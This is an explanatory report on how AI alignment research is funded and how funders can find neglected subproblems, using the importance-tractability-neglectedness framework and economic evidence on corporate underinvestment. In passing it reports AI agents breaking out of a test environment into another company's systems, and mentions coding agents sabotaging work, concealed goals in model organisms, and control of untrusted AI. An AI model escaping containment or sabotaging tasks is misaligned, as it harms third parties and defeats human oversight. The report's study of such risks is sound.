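# Funding neglected problems in AI alignment research

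## Who pays for alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as intended, including systems too capable for people to check directly. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, says these systems should also avoid doing damage along the way and remain under human supervision and control. It warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones. AI companies do much of this research, and they have reasons to prefer the parts that also help their products. Governments, foundations and universities pay for the rest. Public and charitable funders therefore have to work out which parts the companies will leave undone and find people to do them.

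Alignment research divides into subproblems that teams can work on and funders can pay for separately. The best known is learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. By a proxy count in *A genealogy of AI safety*, preprints on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it went from a safety topic to standard practice in machine learning.

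That method only works if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal numbers, so that they don't have to rely on its outputs alone. Other researchers deliberately give AI models a flaw, such as a concealed goal, to study how the flaw arises and whether their tools can find it. These models are called model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

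Multi-agent safety is the study of risks that arise when many AI systems interact. For example, two pricing agents that each behave acceptably alone might still collude. Safety by design means trying to build AI whose safety follows from its construction and not from testing alone, perhaps by proving a limit on what the system can do. Mathematical theory is broader. Researchers try to prove, for instance, when a learning system will pick up the goal its trainers meant, or when a weak judge can supervise a strong system. These subproblems overlap, since a proof about AI debate is both theory and scalable oversight.

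Funders rarely treat alignment as a separate category. Their published totals usually cover all of AI safety, which also includes policy, cybersecurity, protection against misuse and the training of newcomers. So most of the sums below overstate what goes to alignment.

### Four kinds of payer

AI companies have the most capable models, which everyone else lacks, and the computing power to train and study them. They also pay far better. Some of the people whom the foundation Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it does safety and interpretability research itself because the work has for-profit value as well as public benefit.

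Philanthropy can pay for outside experts to study AI companies' models, but the companies decide whether and on what terms those experts get access. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then gave three outside researchers access for six days, one from the nonprofit Redwood Research and two from the evaluation group METR. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces Redwood's funding to Coefficient Giving, which had awarded it the $36 million grant in November 2025.

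A government can get somewhat better access to models and computing. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release and has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It has a budget of £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. It also gives grants, mainly through the Alignment Project, a £27 million international fund whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university work on interpretability, control and robustness. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says that government moves slowly and that the British and American state institutes have struggled to keep staff, though as the head of a foundation he has an interest in the comparison.

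Foundations can give money quickly and with few conditions. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions an initial $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the funding 12 days after the first conversation. Foundations can also buy computing power for their grantees, and Coefficient now urges some of them to ask for more. But foundations cannot supply frontier models, so grantees have to arrange access to unreleased systems with the companies that develop them.

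Universities also pay for alignment research, though much of their research money comes from the other three funders. They contribute salaried time, graduate students, and people from disciplines that AI companies hire less often. They are short of computing power, so a professor with a good idea about large models may have no way to test it.

### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

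These are commitments, some of which cover several years. Redwood's latest grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three. Not all of the money goes to technical research. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, technical AI safety grants totaled $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the figures in both documents were counted the same way, technical research received a bit under half of the 2025 total, and alignment in the strict sense received less than that.

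For the other foundations the best single source is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by an online grant-making platform. Many of its figures are guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The nine largest, as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Staff on AI safety (full-time equivalent) |
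|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1bn | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30m | $100m | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen pooled donors | no figure | $100m | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn; since 2026 also Moskovitz | $35m | $64m | 10 |
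| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45m | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15m | $40m | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | 2 |

Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because Manifund added up two whole funds from the public grants database, one of which also funds work outside AI. The database omits some very large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The figures in the table are reliable to one significant digit at most.

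The expected figures for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. Three of the nine rows draw on Moskovitz's money and two on Tallinn's, so there are fewer independent sources than names. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that public attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

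### The money still to come

Two much larger pools of money may change that. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held equity and share rights in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. Its giving has since increased sharply. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the *New York Times*, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

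Alignment gets only part of this. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers AI model safety, biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and that the foundation planned to put $25 billion into AI resilience and medical research together in the years ahead. He accepts that AI companies already invest heavily in model safety, and wants the foundation to fund complementary work, such as independent institutions to evaluate models and advances in alignment science that help the whole field. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* gives a similar list: independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. According to Manifund, as of 1 November the foundation had not published a list of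 these grants or a way to apply for one.

The other pool is Anthropic stock. The company went public on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reviews the charitable promises attached to its shares. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, worth about $112 billion at that price. Staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by an outside estimate, and the company's matching scheme would add roughly $53 billion. A company-owned Public Benefit Fund also holds about $74 billion in stock.

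Very little of this money can be donated yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders face restrictions of up to a year. The founders have not settled on recipients, and their pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic describes the Public Benefit Fund as a vehicle for new kinds of giving, with help for workers displaced by AI as its main example, while safety research stays inside the company, so alignment researchers probably cannot count on the fund. The founders and staff are a better prospect. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that some of them have close ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to giving where money does the most good. Sympathy with that movement led Coefficient Giving to AI safety years before most donors.

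Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. She assumed that they would pay out 10% a year, which gives $37 billion a year across all causes. Berger uses a similar figure of $40 billion. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At those rates, $370 billion would yield between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion a year. The same contributor thinks Ransohoff's estimate could also turn out to be far too low.

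If alignment received 1% of the money, it would get $370 million a year under Ransohoff's assumption, more than Coefficient committed to its whole AI safety portfolio in 2025. Under the pessimistic assumption, it would get $37 million to $56 million a year, which would be useful but far from transformative. Either amount would rise and fall with AI share prices. TNW points out that a crash would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies just when the case for scrutiny grew stronger.

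Even if none of the new fortunes reach the field, Coefficient has already grown enough that total funding is no longer the obvious shortage it was. The question is increasingly which subproblems get the money, and the distribution looks very uneven. Redwood alone is getting more than $70 million over two years. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three other funders together offered up to $10 million in a joint call for research on multi-agent safety. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 in its first round, to eight of more than 100 applicants. A field can receive more than a billion dollars a year and still have areas that run on little more than $100,000. These figures don't prove that Redwood, multi-agent safety or corrigibility has the wrong amount, and corrigibility researchers can also apply elsewhere.

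Nobody has a reliable breakdown of alignment funding by subproblem. The closest is Trace, a public database of AI safety grants that *Announcing Trace* introduced in August 2026. By November it covered $3.5 billion in grants, which users can sort by cause area. But AI does most of the tagging, and Manifund, which runs the database, warns that the tags may be wrong.

Another reason to watch how funding is distributed is that the number of grant-makers has grown more slowly than the funding. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. Grant-makers who are short of time will find it easier to enlarge a grant to an existing team than to create a team for a problem that has none. Coefficient's chief executive writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that helping to start new grantees takes far more labour per dollar at first, though it can produce better results later.

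### The funder's instruments

A funder can direct money toward a particular subproblem in several ways. These differ mostly in who chooses the problem and whether the money comes before or after the work.

- An open grant goes to an applicant who proposes their own project within a broad area. The training organisation BlueDot Impact gives up to $20,000 this way, and takes five days on average to decide.
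- A targeted call, or request for proposals, invites applications on problems that the funder has named. The multi-agent safety call was one.
- A fellowship pays a person for a fixed period of training or research, usually with a mentor.
- A founding grant pays to set up an organisation that does not yet exist, such as Tsimerman's institute.
- An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5 million to $20 million to get leading AI labs to inspect one another's security under independent supervision.
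- A benchmark is a shared task with a fixed way of scoring, which lets researchers compare methods. It can cost little to build, and it pays nobody directly.
- Computing credits are free use of someone else's machines or models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 of them for safety research on models that anyone can download. At the other extreme, the chip maker NVIDIA has promised British research on the safety and security of AI agents computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

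## What makes a research problem neglected

A research problem is neglected if it gets less work than its value and prospects justify, and this shortfall will probably continue. A subproblem with little funding isn't necessarily neglected, because it might matter less than it seems, nobody might have a workable idea for it, or a large funder might be about to arrive.

The simplest test of whether a problem is underfunded is whether another dollar would do more good there than on any other problem, given what everyone else will spend. Nobody can observe this directly, so philanthropists break it into parts and estimate each one.

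### The formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Coefficient Giving, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) defined tractability mathematically. The careers charity 80,000 Hours then published a version in which the three factors multiply, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Funders still use the framework. Junior grant-makers on Coefficient's technical AI safety team may write assessments of the importance, tractability and neglectedness of projects the team might start, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

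| Factor | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | How much good a solution would do |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | How far more work would get |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | How little people already spend |

Multiplying importance, tractability, and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel. Neglectedness is the reciprocal of existing spending. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a problem that already has $100 million, and a 50% increase for one that has $2 million. So "neglectedness" in the formula means only that little work is being done on a problem, and a problem can score very high on it and still not be worth funding.

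Fin Moorhouse points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) that the formula is true by definition because terms cancel. It becomes informative only with an added assumption about how progress depends on spending. The usual assumption is that tractability stays constant, so every doubling of total spending buys the same amount of progress. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. With these logarithmic returns, progress is *a* × ln(*W*), where *W* is total spending and *a* is a constant, and the next dollar adds *a*/*W*.

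### Why early money should go further

Cotton-Barratt derives this pattern by assuming that a research field contains many separate questions, that their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, and that harder questions are not systematically more valuable. Suppose ten questions cost $100,000 each to answer, ten cost $1 million each and ten cost $10 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest questions spend $1 million on the first ten, $10 million on the next ten and $100 million on the last ten. Each batch is worth about the same but costs ten times as much as the one before.

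A single problem can behave the same way if nobody knows how hard it is. Moorhouse imagines a problem where work has value only if someone solves it completely, and gives alignment as a possible example. If a solution could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, raising total spending from $2 million to $3 million adds ln(3/2) ÷ ln(10,000), or about 4.4 percentage points, to the chance of success. Moorhouse uses the model to warn against the common argument that spending on a problem is slightly below what it needs and a little more will solve it. When the cost is this uncertain, a little more probably won't determine whether the problem is solved.

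Some evidence suggests that returns to research diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of a series on setting research priorities, lists drug approvals and past research progress among the data that fit his law. Scannell, in work published by the OECD, reports that after adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on drug research in 1950 contributed about 100 times as much to new drugs as a dollar spent in 2010, though the trend has since improved modestly. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, perhaps because people working at the same time interfere with each other's work. But the drug industry is vastly bigger than any alignment subproblem, and these findings provide little evidence about how returns change between a problem's first dollar and its first few million.

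### A worked example

A funder with $1 million to give might be choosing between two equally valuable and tractable alignment subproblems, one with $100 million of existing work and the other with $2 million.

In the crowded problem, the grant adds ln(101/100), or about 0.010 units of progress. In the small one it adds ln(3/2), or about 0.405, which is 41 times as much. (Dividing $100 million by $2 million would suggest 50 times, but a $1 million grant is large enough to make the small problem noticeably less neglected as it is spent.)

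If AI companies are about to raise spending on the small problem to $50 million, whatever the funder does, the grant will add ln(51/50), or about 0.020, which is only about twice what it would add in the crowded problem. Today's spending is the same whether or not that increase is coming, so the funder cannot detect it by counting today's grants and researchers. The funder also needs to forecast what others will spend.

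A funder can back a problem that companies will probably take up, provided there is a real chance that they won't. If there is a 50% chance that companies take it up, the small problem's expected advantage is about 21 times. At 90% it is still about 6 times, because the advantage is so large if they don't.

The calculation also ignores timing. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that people trying to reduce existential risks should prefer earlier work, all else equal, partly because more people will probably join later. If early results shape what the companies do with their $48 million, a factor of 2 is too low.

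A problem gets too little funding when the next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does equal good everywhere when spending is proportional to importance times tractability. The two subproblems in the example should therefore have equal budgets, and the one with $2 million is badly underfunded. If it were worth a fiftieth as much as the other, $2 million would be the right budget.

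Factors like 41 look more precise than they are. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a factor of 100, and it treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. A factor of 41 is 3.2 points, which is below the four-point threshold, and a factor of 2 is 0.6 points, which is a close call.

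### Four things that look like neglect

A problem with few papers and few grants may be one that researchers consider hopeless. For example, nobody has a definition of deception precise enough to support a proof that a large language model will never deceive its users, and the model has billions of parameters. A researcher who avoids the problem for those reasons has judged it intractable, and more money won't change that judgement. 80,000 Hours gives a similar example in ageing, which causes almost two thirds of ill health. Few institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think doing so is too hard.

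A judgement that a problem is hopeless can be wrong. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models someone who brainstorms approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed effort among them. A failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, and the person can't tell which. In this model, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. So a funder should find out what evidence supports a judgement of "hopeless", because two failed projects that used the same method are weak evidence against a different one.

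Other problems are premature. In 2015, nobody gave language models concealed goals to test whether investigators could find them, because no language model was capable enough to have goals worth concealing. A grant for model organisms of deception would have achieved very little then, but the same money could fund real experiments some years later, on much better models.

But waiting has a downside. In the model from *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024), the benefit of a discovery first rises and then falls as the question moves further from what people already know. An answer far beyond the frontier can still be worthwhile, because later researchers work to connect it to existing knowledge. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) limits that argument. In its simplest case, with two periods and no research costs, a planner with full control would never leap ahead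 and then go back to fill the gap. Gans therefore treats the leap as a second-best measure. A funder who can pay for the next step has less reason to pay for a leap.

A problem can look neglected because work on it is secret. An AI company might train monitors to catch its own coding agents sabotaging their work, and publish nothing for fear of helping rivals or teaching future models how the monitors operate. Anyone who counts papers and public grants will miss this work. Paying a university to repeat it would do little for that company's safety, but it could do a lot for everyone else, who can't use an unpublished method. The funder should ask what it would cost to make a method public, since persuading the company to publish may be cheaper than a new research programme.

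Finally, people may be studying the problem under another name. Economists have worked for years on whether pricing algorithms learn to collude, usually as a question of competition policy. A funder who searches for "multi-agent safety" will miss much of that work. 80,000 Hours calls such work "indirect effort" and thinks most of the progress on ageing comes from indirect effort in general biomedical research. It usually leaves indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score instead, because researchers in related fields will already have tried many of the promising ideas. A funder who leaves out indirect effort without lowering the tractability score will overrate the problem.

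Applicants can also make a problem look more neglected by naming it narrowly. "AI debate about mathematical proofs" will always look more neglected than "scalable oversight", just as malaria in one country looks more neglected than global health. 80,000 Hours warns that anyone with a motive can make a problem look more pressing by changing its scope. Funders can guard against this by using the same scope to estimate a problem's value and to count existing spending. If they count only debates about proofs as existing work, they can claim only the value of better debates about proofs.

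### Problems that are too small

Critics have disputed the framework's assumption of diminishing returns since the framework became popular. *Against neglectedness* (2017) argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight and doesn't justify that weight well enough. If returns were linear, a grant would do as much in the crowded problem as in the small one, and the factor of 41 would fall to 1.

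Returns to work on a neglected problem might increase at first. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) writes that he used to think it was an advantage that almost nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. He came to see it as also a disadvantage, because the first person to work on a problem has to do the set-up work, starting with learning a subject that nobody has written up. A lone alignment researcher has the same trouble, with no colleagues to catch mistakes, no shared code, no agreed test of success, and few reviewers who could judge the results.

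The worked example comes out very differently if the small problem needs a minimum amount of funding. Suppose work on it produces nothing until total spending reaches $5 million, enough for a few people and their tools, and has logarithmic returns above that. The $1 million grant raises spending from $2 million to $3 million and achieves nothing, so the crowded problem is the better choice. A grant of about $3.2 million does equally well on either problem. An $8 million grant raises spending on the small problem to $10 million and adds ln(10/5), or about 0.69, which is about nine times the 0.077 it would add in the crowded problem.

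So the same problem can be a poor choice for a small funder and an excellent one for a large funder. A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size instead of for the next dollar. The minimum size also reverses the effect of the companies' arrival. If they raise spending to $50 million, they pay the set-up costs, and the small funder's $1 million goes from useless to twice as good as in the crowded problem.

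Small funders could also pool their money. If ten of them each put $1 million into a different new problem, they may achieve nothing, but the same $10 million would take one problem well past the minimum funding it needs. In *Concave and convex altruism* (2022), Moorhouse suggests pledges that take effect only if others bring the total up to a target. For projects with high start-up costs, he also proposes a different rule, in which the funder estimates what fraction of the problem the project could solve in a reasonable best case, how much money would give it a good chance of success, and how likely it would be to succeed with that money. The average return is the value of that fraction times the probability of success, divided by the whole cost. The funder then backs the project with the highest average return in full or not at all.

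Defenders of the framework concede part of this. Cotton-Barratt says that logarithmic returns can break down near the beginning or end of a field. 80,000 Hours accepts that increasing returns might hold at very small scales, but is unsure even of that, because the first work on a problem also shows whether it deserves more. It thinks increasing returns are more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) tries to fix the problem by replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which compares what the next unit of work achieves with the average over the whole problem. Leverage stays at 1 if returns are linear, and can start low and then rise if there are set-up costs.

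The critics seem right about the smallest subproblems. Some areas of alignment run on a few hundred thousand dollars, and the logarithmic formula is least reliable there. The minimum funding needed will also vary, because a mathematician can start on the theory of AI debate with very little equipment, while experiments on large models need engineers and computing power from the first day.

### Neglect for good reasons

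Another criticism is that a field may be empty because informed people have judged that it doesn't merit more funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) argues that neglectedness predicts little when other funders are well informed and share the same values, because they would already have moved money to wherever it did the most good. A problem that receives $2 million and one that receives $100 million could then both be funded at the right level, with the next dollar equally useful in each.

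Neglectedness and tractability are also likely to be linked, and Moorhouse uses an example to show how badly this can distort an estimate. Someone flips a coin to decide which of two puzzles to hide in a box. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. An hour's work on the hidden puzzle is worth less than $1, because the $1,000 puzzle will almost certainly go unsolved. Multiplying the average reward (about $500) by the average chance of success (about one half) gives $250 instead. A funder who averages each factor separately could make the same mistake with a valuable problem that researchers avoid because it is hard.

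The main reply is that other funders often have different aims. 80,000 Hours says neglectedness is a good guide only when a problem is "neglected for bad reasons", and one important bad reason is that others don't value the result. Someone who cares about an outcome ten times as much as the average person should expect to find opportunities about ten times as good by their own standards. AI companies may know more about alignment than any foundation, but they have products to sell, so their lack of interest in a problem is weaker evidence of its value to the public.

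How much weight this suspicion deserves depends on the size of the original advantage. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that researchers have avoided the small problem for a good reason, and that in that case it is 100 times less tractable than it looks. The advantage then drops from a factor of 41 to about 21. The funder would have to be more than 98% sure that researchers had a good reason before the crowded problem became the better choice. But if the companies are going to move into the small problem and its advantage is only a factor of 2, an even chance is enough to eliminate the advantage. So when the gap in spending is small or about to close, a funder should examine carefully why others stayed away.

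### What a grant adds

All these calculations assume that a $1 million grant adds $1 million of work, but it often adds less. Additionality is the part of a grant's result that would not have happened without the grant.

Suppose a funder gives a team the $1 million it needs, but there was a 60% chance that a second funder would otherwise have paid. In that case, the second funder can spend its money on something else, which does, say, a quarter as much good by the first funder's standards. On average, the grant then achieves 40% of the project's value plus 60% of a quarter of it, or 55%. This is little more than half of what the grant appears to achieve, even if the research is excellent and the team spends every dollar as promised.

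The grant's effect depends heavily on who gets the savings. If another safety foundation does, most of the money probably stays in the field. If an AI company would have paid for the work, it can spend the savings on its products, in which case the grant has added only the 40%.

Grants can also attract money from other funders. If a $1 million grant to the small problem attracted another $2 million from outside alignment, total spending on the problem would rise from $2 million to $5 million. That adds ln(5/2), or about 0.92, more than twice the effect of the grant alone. Funders often claim this effect, but it is real only if the other funders would otherwise have spent their money on something less useful.

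Displacement is a particular risk in AI safety because one foundation, Coefficient Giving, provides so much of the money. A small funder who backs a project that Coefficient was about to support mainly frees Coefficient's money for the next project on its list. The small funder adds more by backing work that Coefficient has not had time to consider, or has turned down for reasons the funder disagrees with.

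## Why companies leave some alignment problems alone

In the worked example, the small problem's advantage over the crowded one fell from a factor of 41 to about 2 once AI companies moved in. A funder would therefore like to know in advance which problems the companies will leave alone. Economists have worked on the general version of this question since around 1960, and their results suggest a short argument:

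1. Companies underfund research whose benefits they cannot keep.
2. Companies underfund research that takes a long time to pay off.
3. Some alignment problems have both features.
4. So companies will underfund those problems.

The evidence on how companies treat research in general is decent, though most of it comes from other industries. Deciding which alignment problems companies are likely to leave alone is harder. A 2024 study named three, and at least one AI company has since worked seriously on one of them.

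### Benefits a company cannot keep

A company that pays for a discovery rarely keeps all the benefit. Economists call the share it can keep appropriability. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, imagines elaborate tests which show that a metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who later uses the metal for that reason, as well as any inventor who hears about them and tries similar metals, and that inventor's customers. To collect from all these people, the firm that ran the tests would need patent laws that Arrow calls "unimaginably complex". Selling the finding directly is also difficult, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay for it.

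Arrow gives two more reasons why companies do too little research. Research is risky, and a company can't insure itself against failure without weakening its incentive to succeed. A discovery also costs almost nothing to reuse, so any price that rewards the discoverer will stop some people from using it. He expects the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results serve only as inputs to other research. He concludes that government, or some other body that isn't run for profit, has to pay for some of this research.

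Richard Nelson made a similar case in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still thinks that companies spending their own money won't do much basic research, and that universities are a better home for it because they are more inclined to publish. But he no longer treats universities and public programmes as mere responses to "market failure". They have strengths and limitations of their own, and the fact that companies do something badly is at best part of the reason someone else should do it. An alignment funder could easily make the same mistake by showing that companies neglect a problem and assuming that a university would do better.

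Companies have a commercial incentive to use learning from human feedback. The method is public, but a company that applies it gets a more helpful product and keeps the revenue. The incentive is weaker for work that lowers the chance of an AI disaster, because most of the people it protects aren't customers and the company can't charge them. Publishing the work also benefits rivals, while keeping it secret lets the company retain more of the benefit but leaves rivals' systems less safe. This difficulty in capturing the benefits of research, called low appropriability, can do harm by discouraging companies from doing the research or from sharing it.

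The largest AI companies are probably less affected than Arrow's typical firm. He notes that a big corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurance company. A company that sells one general model for coding, search and customer service can also use an unexpected finding in all three. This helps explain why AI companies fund some research with no obvious product, such as interpretability.

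### Results that come late

The best evidence on slow research comes from cancer drugs. To win approval, a company usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer for patients who would survive for years anyway. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private firm funded the 3-year trial in patients with advanced disease, while the US National Cancer Institute funded the 18-year trial in patients with early disease.

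The economists then looked for the same pattern across cancer research. They matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 groups of patients, mostly defined by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Cancers that had spread to distant organs, where about 10% of patients survive five years, had nearly 12,000 trials. Localised cancers, where about 70% survive, had about 6,000, and there were 523 prevention trials. Across the 201 groups, those with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average.

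This alone doesn't show that companies are too impatient, because early-stage cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, and a public planner would also prefer quick projects to slow ones. Budish and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons.

For leukaemias and other blood cancers, regulators often accept surrogate endpoints, such as blood cell counts, in place of survival, so a trial need not take longer just because patients live longer. Other cancers tend to get less research when patients survive longer, but blood cancers don't show this pattern. Where patients die quickly and a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers get about as much research as other cancers. That makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier or more popular to study.

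The other comparison was between funders. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, but about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known type of funder, essentially all were publicly funded. Regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

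Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life, worth about $89 billion, because of long delays. This is what shorter trials could have saved, so it overstates the harm from corporate impatience alone.

The cancer study by Budish and colleagues is good evidence that companies can badly neglect slow research, but weak evidence about how much AI companies do so. The study offers two explanations for its results and can't tell which matters more. Managers and investors may be impatient, or the patent system may be at fault, because a patent's 20 years usually start at invention and a long trial leaves fewer of them. AI companies probably depend much less on patents than drug companies do, so if patents explain most of the effect, most of it would be absent in AI. Impatience would still affect AI companies, but nobody has measured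 its effect separately.

A five-year programme in alignment theory would be quick by the standards of cancer prevention, but it is slow for a company that releases several models a year. The blood cancer result suggests that companies may take up a slow problem once there is an accepted early measure of progress.

### What AI companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted what companies had published and then asked what the companies stood to gain, to find out which alignment problems fit the pattern. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each into one category. The study covered slightly more than alignment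 because it included protection against misuse.

For each category, they considered three incentives for companies to do the research. It can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help the company comply with regulation, or make its AI systems more useful. The forecasts in the last column cover the few years after 2024.

| Research area | Papers | Share | Main incentives | Forecast |
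|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes products more helpful and less offensive | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Impresses recruits; may help with rules on explaining decisions | No large fall |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% | Prevents embarrassing failures; opens up high-stakes uses | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Regulators increasingly require them | No large fall |
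| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Restraints could make AI agents less useful | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Fewer false answers make products more reliable | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Slow, speculative and no help to current products | Stays neglected |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Helps with privacy law | Some increase |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Could cause alarm, regulation or legal liability | Stays neglected |
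| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Hard to say which company is to blame for a failure | Stays neglected |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Little incentive for or against | Increase if outsiders show it works |

Five of every eight papers were on human feedback or interpretability, but a popular category can contain neglected problems. "Enhancing human feedback" includes both the methods used to train chatbots and AI debate, which was years from practical use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were nearly ready. A funder relying on the category's 39% share of papers would therefore have overestimated how much of scalable oversight was well covered.

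Control is the study of how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a weaker, trusted model check its code. Companies had published no papers on it and it had little commercial appeal, so a commenter on the LessWrong forum asked why it wasn't on the list of neglected areas. Delaney and colleagues saw no conflict between control and the companies' interests, so they expected companies to adopt it if outside researchers showed that it worked. A grant for this kind of problem can do a lot of good even if companies later take over the work, because they might not do so without the demonstration.

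The count is rough. It leaves out unpublished work, which may be especially common in research on robustness, and it also misses some published work. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the study had missed about half of his company's interpretability papers. One of the researchers agreed that this was a limitation and replied that the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website.

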